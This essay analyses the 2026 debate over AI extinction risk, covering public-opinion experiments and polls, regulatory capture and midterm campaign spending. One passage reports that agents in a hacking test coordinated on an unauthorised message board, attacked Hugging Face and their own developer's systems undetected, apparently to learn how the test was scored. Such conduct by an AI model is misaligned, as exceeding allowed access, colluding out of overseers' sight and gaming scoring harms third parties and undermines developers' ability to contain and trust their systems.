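This list is a debunking argument aimed at a sceptic. If Pinker expects a plateau at every stage, the fact that he expects one now is little evidence that it is near. The argument doesn't show that progress will never plateau, and Alexander himself expects it to level off eventually.

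Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep becoming more capable. But a more capable system might still have no reason to harm anyone, and experiments in biology or engineering take time however clever the experimenter is. The usual reply to Pinker's point about domination is the older argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. It is much more useful to examine how far that argument holds for the systems companies actually train than to ask what sort of people worry about AI seeking power.

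Pinker published a long rejoinder on 23 November. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the most likely year in *AI 2027* when it was published, was about six weeks away. The scenario's median dates were somewhat later. A quiet 2027 would therefore count against the scenario's timing, but it would be only weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of extinction at some later date.

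### What Gary Marcus accepts and what he doubts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, distinguished more carefully than most commentators between whether the insiders are sincere and whether their claims are true. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Marcus accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that at least some people at the AI companies believe what they say. He also condemned attempts to discredit Coxon with falsehoods about his time at Anthropic and unsupported claims that he was a Democratic operative.

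Marcus thinks the insiders understand AI but know much less about the rest of the world, including how wars work. Someone can understand how a model learns without knowing whether it could kill every person on Earth. Marcus is asking whether the insiders' knowledge covers the claim they are making, so he isn't committing the genetic fallacy.

Gary Marcus argues that even if a superintelligence existed and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would annihilate the entire human species. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's answer weak and unconvincing. He does expect superintelligence to arrive eventually, and his doubts are mainly about total extinction and the near future. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes another post, in which he called Coxon's perspective "plausible" but thought Coxon was exaggerating what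 AI would do soon. The same article criticises AI sceptics on the left who dismiss every warning by reflex because doing so suits what they already believe.

### Evidence about the danger itself

Surveys show what experts think beyond a few famous names. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, so the typical researcher was less worried than Hubinger but not certain that all would be well. These figures are still opinions, and Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

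The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Although the two questions are very similar, the combined forecasts gave an even chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. People whose forecasts can shift by 69 years with the wording probably can't distinguish a 5% risk of extinction from a 10% one.

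Specialists in particular weapons can test the step that Marcus finds missing. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone trying to cause extinction would have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. His own study is also limited, because it covers three methods that humans already know about, and people who fear superintelligence expect it to find others.

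The behaviour of existing systems is the most direct evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most striking case. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had tried to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Singal adds that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

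The incident counts against the view that developers can easily foresee and contain what their agents do, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents wish to dominate. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They were also in a hacking test, so the attempt to hack is less surprising than the coordination and the choice of target. People discovered the attack within days and recovered from it, whereas the extinction argument concerns a failure that allows no recovery.

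More incidents of this kind may not settle the dispute, because optimists and pessimists rarely disagree about current facts, according to Koçak and colleagues. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months but produced little agreement. Tests on successive models would be more informative than another isolated incident. If each new generation broke its limits more often under the same safeguards, the pessimists' forecast would become more likely. A decline would make LeCun's forecast more likely.

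## Does talk of extinction change what the public worries about?

Even a correct warning about extinction could do harm if it drew attention away from damage AI is already causing. Many critics of the technology industry believe this is happening, but experiments and polls offer little evidence of it in public opinion. The effects on newspapers and funding are harder to judge because few researchers have measured them.

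### What the distraction claim says

The distraction claim is that attention to extinction draws concern, money or action away from present harms, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. To test this, researchers have to compare the attention these harms receive with what they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Evidence that extinction gets a lot of coverage, or that bias gets too little, isn't enough.

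The claim also combines effects that can occur separately. Stories about extinction could make readers care less about bias. They could displace newspaper stories about bias without changing readers' opinions. Or they could persuade a foundation to spend money on superintelligence instead of giving it to a civil-rights group. An experiment on readers doesn't measure what editors and foundations do.

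Some experts voiced this worry before ChatGPT existed. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is an easy and vivid subject, but that the easiest risk to discuss isn't necessarily the greatest. The complaint became common in 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

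El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a particularly strong version of the claim. He argues that governments and donors waste resources on machines that do not exist, that large companies gain influence by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and that the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but measures none of them.

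*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that several effects of extinction talk combine to distract people from present harms. In this version, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn that debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for those risks.

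They think the part of the argument about investment is weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Some of the extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk has an interest in this conclusion because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning.

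Companies can use the distraction claim too. Swoboda and colleagues count Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who said that current problems deserve full attention and that predictions about future systems were speculative. Meta was developing such systems at the time. A company might benefit from talking about present harms if that delayed rules on its next model.

### Ten thousand people and five headlines

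The best evidence on individual opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

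The researchers randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only their subject would differ between groups.

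Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it would have if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading about extinction.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in average rating | Significant after correction for many tests? |
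|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly missed |
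| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |

The headlines about extinction made people take that danger somewhat more seriously. The increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the possible range, a fair amount for five headlines.

Six of the seven changes in the ratings of immediate harm are increases, although only one of these is statistically clear. The ratings should have fallen if those headlines distracted people from present harms. The clear increase is plausible because someone who has just read that AI could end humanity may also find it easier to believe that AI could spread false news.

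The one decrease, in the second experiment, deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and larger experiment found a small increase instead. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect on opinion, but they don't rule out a small one. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

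Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that existential harms could end humanity. Perhaps many people rate the impact of biased decisions and job losses so high that the scale leaves little room for anything worse. Or perhaps they answer from a general feeling about AI and don't compare the outcomes closely.

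The experiments have other limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas people may see such stories every week for years. Participants only had to report their concern, which required no sacrifice. They could also rate every danger highly, but the distraction claim is about what happens when people must choose. The first two experiments did include a ranking of the risks, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Above all, the experiments did not test the decisions of editors, donors or legislators.

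*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, draws the same conclusion from the experiments. They are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other worries about AI, but they leave open whether it diverts research funding or regulators' attention.

Some critics have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for his scepticism about AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to see talk of extinction as a distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't what persuaded him. He had seen campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics benefit from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

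### Which warnings make people want to act?

Talk of extinction would be a poor distraction from AI's other harms if most people found those harms more compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this in October 2025 on 1,063 American adults. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

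Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and chose the most and the least compelling of the four. Respondents therefore could not call every message important, as they could on a rating scale. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk came last. It ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups and reached only fourth place among people aged 18 to 24.

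The method measures only relative strength. If all 18 messages had made people determined to write to Congress, one theme would still have finished last. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health, and a different message about extinction might have done better or worse. Finally, calling a message compelling is much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

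Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the group argues openly for this in the paper. They believe that the risk of extinction is real, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect this to create political demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They therefore have an interest in showing that their approach works, but not in playing down the danger of extinction.

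In this case, people who fear extinction are deliberately drawing attention to unemployment and lonely teenagers, which is the opposite of distracting the public from such problems. A critic could object that they are using these problems as a means to another end, but could hardly say that they are hiding them.

They also argued that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise people. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low since 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. That conclusion was reasonable in November 2025 but is less secure now that so many people have seen Jacob Coxon's resignation post, although reading a post takes far less commitment than joining a campaign.

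### What did the warnings of 2026 do to opinion?

In 2026, Americans heard about extinction from real people for weeks, which makes up for one weakness of the experiments. Polls can show whether opinion changed, but they can less easily show why it did.

The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans from 22 to 28 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so its results provide a baseline. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned.

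| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly the whole increase came between 2022 and 2023. The first wave of public warnings came in that period, including the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. But ChatGPT also appeared then, and millions of people used a capable AI system for the first time, so the timing can't show which of these worried people. And the question is about daily life, so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

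Fear about jobs kept growing after general concern had levelled off. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) shows a rise from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Talk of extinction evidently didn't stop people from worrying more about work, and the figures give no evidence that they would have worried even more without it.

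General opinion of AI changed little in September, despite the publicity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question began in March. If the August poll was about the same size, a difference of almost four points could arise by chance, which is more than the three-point rise.

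Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, similarly found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Many of the people the warnings could frighten may already have disliked AI.

Concern about extinction itself was widespread that month. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Republicans and Democrats gave fairly similar answers.

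The polls don't show whether the September warnings raised these figures, because they don't include answers to an identical question about extinction from before Coxon's post. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. But concern about losing control is not the same as concern about human survival, so the difference between 60% and 73% could come from the wording.

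The answers may not be careful estimates either. The 17% who thought destruction almost certain were far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of over 10% caused widespread alarm. In the Politico poll, only 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause.

The polls give better evidence on whether fear of extinction replaces other worries. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey published in October. About 80% of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults must have given both answers, so most Americans hold both concerns.

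Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed about that survey, for example, worries mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he can picture running up and down the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI would end up.

When pollsters ask people which worries them more, extinction by an independent AI usually ranks below people misusing AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. But misuse can include future harms as well as present ones such as fake videos and fraud. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would presumably choose it too.

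The CBS survey also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects. One would expect the opposite if each person had a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. The finding doesn't prove that one fear causes another, because some people may distrust AI and give gloomy answers to every question. Their answers could also mask a small tendency in the rest of the public for one worry to displace another.

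### Do editors and donors have less room?

A newspaper has limited pages and reporters, so stories about extinction could displace others even if readers remained interested in both. The answer may depend on whether one counts the articles on a topic or measures their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a year, 10 of them about bias. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it publishes 300 in a year, 20 of them about bias. Bias has fallen from 10% of the AI coverage to under 7%, but the number of articles about it has doubled.

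Existing studies of the news mostly describe how writers present AI and don't test whether talk of extinction changes what the public worries about. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) identify three main debates: whether developers design AI's abilities or let them emerge, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. They used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social-media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023.

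In their last debate, someone may want to slow AI down for the sake of jobs, privacy or human survival, so a story about slower development can address several concerns at once. Anthis and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for its use in health care. Neither finding shows whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of bias or surveillance. A researcher could find out by counting articles on each subject before and after a sudden event such as Coxon's resignation.

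There is somewhat more evidence about attention and money, though it dates from 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings that spring, and several critics of the industry, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster than before. ChatGPT had already increased general interest in AI, so these increases don't show that talk of extinction helped, but they do count against the idea that it left the critics without an audience.

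Foundations also kept funding work on present harms in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also increased its annual funding for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. That November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period they would spend it.

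A foundation can take many months to decide on a grant, so a slower change might not show up in these figures. We also can't tell from them what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. The large sums that Coefficient Giving now spends on AI risk would support the distraction claim only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to groups like the Algorithmic Justice League. Given the funder's roots in effective altruism, it seems more likely that the money would have gone to preventing pandemics.

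### Whose expertise counts?

An objection from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna still stands despite this evidence. They argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that regulators should rely on research into harms AI has already caused, not on what they regarded as publicity about the end of humanity. If they are right, the damage occurs when officials and reporters decide who counts as an expert on AI. Someone who has spent years studying why software wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud may have little to say about superintelligence. If superintelligence becomes the main subject, officials and reporters may not consult her, even though the public cares about her subject as much as ever.

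According to Swoboda and colleagues, *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint, that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion and excluding other perspectives. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That is true, but signatures are weak evidence about whom ministers and journalists consult. A better reply is that the heads of AI companies would be prominent in any debate about AI, because they decide what their companies build. Talk of extinction has also brought attention to critics of those companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton.

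The complaint extends beyond universities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people in rich countries call extinction the most important risk. It points to Kenya, where political disinformation was already causing harm before large language models. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants in the United States and Britain, so their results can't show how the same headlines would affect people in Kenya.

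American voters, at least, don't seem to defer to the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But legislative committees can still invite these executives, even though most voters distrust them.

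## How has talk of doom been used in AI policy, and with what result?

How people describe a danger affects which rules they want and whom they ask for advice. A senator who fears human extinction will want to hear from people who build advanced AI, who may suggest limits on how powerful it becomes. One who worries about software that wrongly turns down loan applications will call lawyers and consumer groups, who are more likely to suggest a right of appeal. Some critics suspect that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it leads to rules that suit them.

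### Three dangers and their remedies

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to develop faster; and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, which concentrates on present harms.

| | Extinction | Acceleration | Present harms |
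|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | a superintelligence with the wrong goals | stagnation and too much regulation | bias, surveillance and exploited workers |
| Who should decide | governments, acting together | entrepreneurs and markets | the communities that AI affects |
| Remedy | a global "off switch" | as little regulation as possible | shared control, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

The danger lawmakers have in mind also affects what a rule measures. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computation used to train a model. That suits a fear of very powerful systems, but it would not cover a small program that wrongly flags people for benefit fraud. The European Union's AI Act bases duties on what a system is used for, so it could cover the small program, but it may not cover a danger that lawmakers did not foresee when they listed the uses.

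Oldenburg and Papyshev show that each camp's remedy follows from its fear, but they don't show that any government adopted a remedy because of a manifesto. They leave open whether such ideas reach officials through lobbying, the press or some other route. Biden's officials may have chosen computation because they feared powerful models, or because it is easy to measure. Rehak (2025) also claims in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that stories about AI influence its regulation, but doesn't test the claim.

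People can also agree on how powerful AI will become and want opposite policies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence because it might escape control, while President Trump wants America to build it before China does. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a word that had long featured in warnings about AI.

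### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that should restrain them so that the rules serve the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The danger is greatest when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI, although *Law Proofing the Future* adds that this doesn't make all regulation futile.

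*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption, because an honest official who wants to understand a new model may have nobody to ask except the company that made it. It also gives two reasons to doubt that AI companies would be the ones to capture a regulator. Technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and many other groups, including lawyers, teachers and media companies, might try to use an AI regulator to protect their own work.

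The economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model describes how moral campaigners and profiteers can back the same rule. Baptists publicly argue for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also favor the ban because they make more money when shops can't sell alcohol.

In the AI version of the "Baptists and bootleggers" model, the Baptists are people who fear extinction, and the bootleggers are large companies that can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than their rivals. The same person may be both. A rule that fits this model isn't necessarily bad, since a ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness even though it enriches bootleggers.

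### From Andreessen to Sacks

By 2023, Andreessen was accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. He has a financial interest in the debate, because his firm invests in AI companies that strict rules might hold back.

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site. But five months earlier he had called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", while objecting that people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he compared a proposed regulator to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences. The regulator would test models before release, and Sacks predicted that the queue for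 testing would let China win.

The accusation grew after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Fat Tail Daily's *The Black Box Problem* (2026) reports that Sacks accused the AI leaders of wanting to form a cartel. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that Stigler answered this question fifty years earlier. His theory was that leaders seek regulation because they expect it to help them.

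Amodei argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he writes that regulation would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company, he also asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing. He is therefore less likely to have adopted the idea to protect a dominant position, although he may have hoped to have one later.

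Sacks thinks the warnings will produce too much regulation, but critics on the left such as Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) think they help companies escape it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that technology leaders warn of catastrophe while demanding subsidised energy and weaker environmental oversight so that they can build faster than China.

Both could be right about different rules. A company might want strict tests for models, which would burden its rivals, and quick permits for its own data centres. But if both strict and weak rules count as evidence of regulatory capture, almost nothing could disprove the charge. Fat Tail Daily mentions a paper from Trinity College Dublin that lists 27 ways large AI companies influence their own regulation, including both exaggerating the dangers and promoting self-regulation. It is more useful to ask who supports a particular rule and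 whom it would burden.

### Who would gain from the rules?

The largest AI companies are divided over strict safety laws, though they should support them if such laws protected them. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, ran for Congress in 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped fund the group that spent $8 million to defeat him, while a group backed by Anthropic spent $15 million to help him. Meta started its own political committee, partly to counter state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

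If state safety laws mainly kept out small competitors, Brockman and Meta would have little reason to spend millions fighting those laws, since OpenAI and Meta can afford lawyers as easily as Anthropic can. They may have misjudged their own interests, but more likely they expected the laws to hurt them more than help them.

The effect on small companies depends on which companies a law covers. Suppose a law costs every company it covers $10 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $50 million. A law that exempts small companies removes this disadvantage, at least until they grow. Biden's threshold similarly excluded start-ups that trained a model with a tenth of the threshold's computation, or that only built products on another company's model.

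Amodei's latest proposal also targets the largest developers. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successor, and that an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days.

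If a company finishes a new model every 180 days, a 14-day wait keeps it from using its best model for this research about 8% of the time. A 90-day wait raises that to 50%, so the law would restrict Anthropic far more than its own policy does. A smaller company well behind the frontier wouldn't have to wait at all, which makes the proposal a poor way to keep start-ups out.

A speed limit might still help Anthropic against another large company, because it is most useful to whoever is behind. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place in a ranking of coding agents. Holding back a large rival is a more plausible commercial motive than fear of start-ups, though Anthropic also slowed its own work without waiting for a law. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no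 safety incident had caused the training delay.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, accepts that the rules would apply only to the leading laboratories, but he has two objections that exempting small companies does not address. He argues that the leading laboratories would end up writing the rules and could then "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He also thinks Amodei says too little about how to control the officials who would control AI.

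The cartel charge is strongest against another part of Amodei's plan. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the American government to exempt them from competition law so they can. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that he admits this is legally difficult. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce are behaving like a cartel, whatever their reasons. If the danger is real, the agreement could still be worth having, but someone other than the companies would need to supervise it.

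The choice of supervisors raises a similar problem. Amodei gives METR as an example of the evaluators he wants inside the laboratories. The American Conservative points out that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that either evaluator is biased, but a government that wanted the public to trust the results would choose and pay the evaluators itself.

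### What did the campaign money buy?

Two networks of political committees, both funded by people who make their money from AI, spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice would mean federal rules in place of state laws such as New York's. Public First, founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, wants stricter regulation. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the details of Anthropic's donations come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

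| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the first $80 million |
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races than Public First, but this is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Public First took more risks and helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

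Bores lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as its rival, Leading the Future, spent opposing him. But Leading the Future also lost support from two donors. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

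Campaign spending also failed to guarantee politicians' support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the November results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but his group deserves little of the credit. An analysis by The Intercept, relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also reports that both networks mostly withdrew after the primaries.

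The campaign was not mainly about extinction either. One of Leading the Future's first adverts was about technology investment and beating China, and didn't mention AI directly. On the other side, many Democrats campaigned against data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. HR NEWS attributes the anger at data centres more to electricity bills than to abstract fears, so researchers who fear superintelligence can't claim the result as support for their forecasts.

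On election night, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He combined two doom narratives to attack the rich, although most of the known refuges have nothing to do with AI.

### From Bletchley to Washington

Governments took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, but their interest had declined by the Paris summit in 2025. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though the institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that it still studies deceptive models and loss of control, alongside misuse, bias and other present problems.

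The retreat was clearer in Washington, where Trump issued an order in 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The order presented the technology as a race and regulation as a possible obstacle.

In January 2026 Amodei blamed the earlier backlash against concern about AI partly on the people who had warned most loudly. He said they had used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this account false and unhelpful. Whether or not Amodei is right, Trump's opposition to regulation and his desire to beat China are enough to explain his order. With those aims, he would have had reason to reject even a carefully worded warning.

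By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to require safety tests and block dangerous models, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month, and other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

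Under the accord, each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works
- bring in an independent outside auditor
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process

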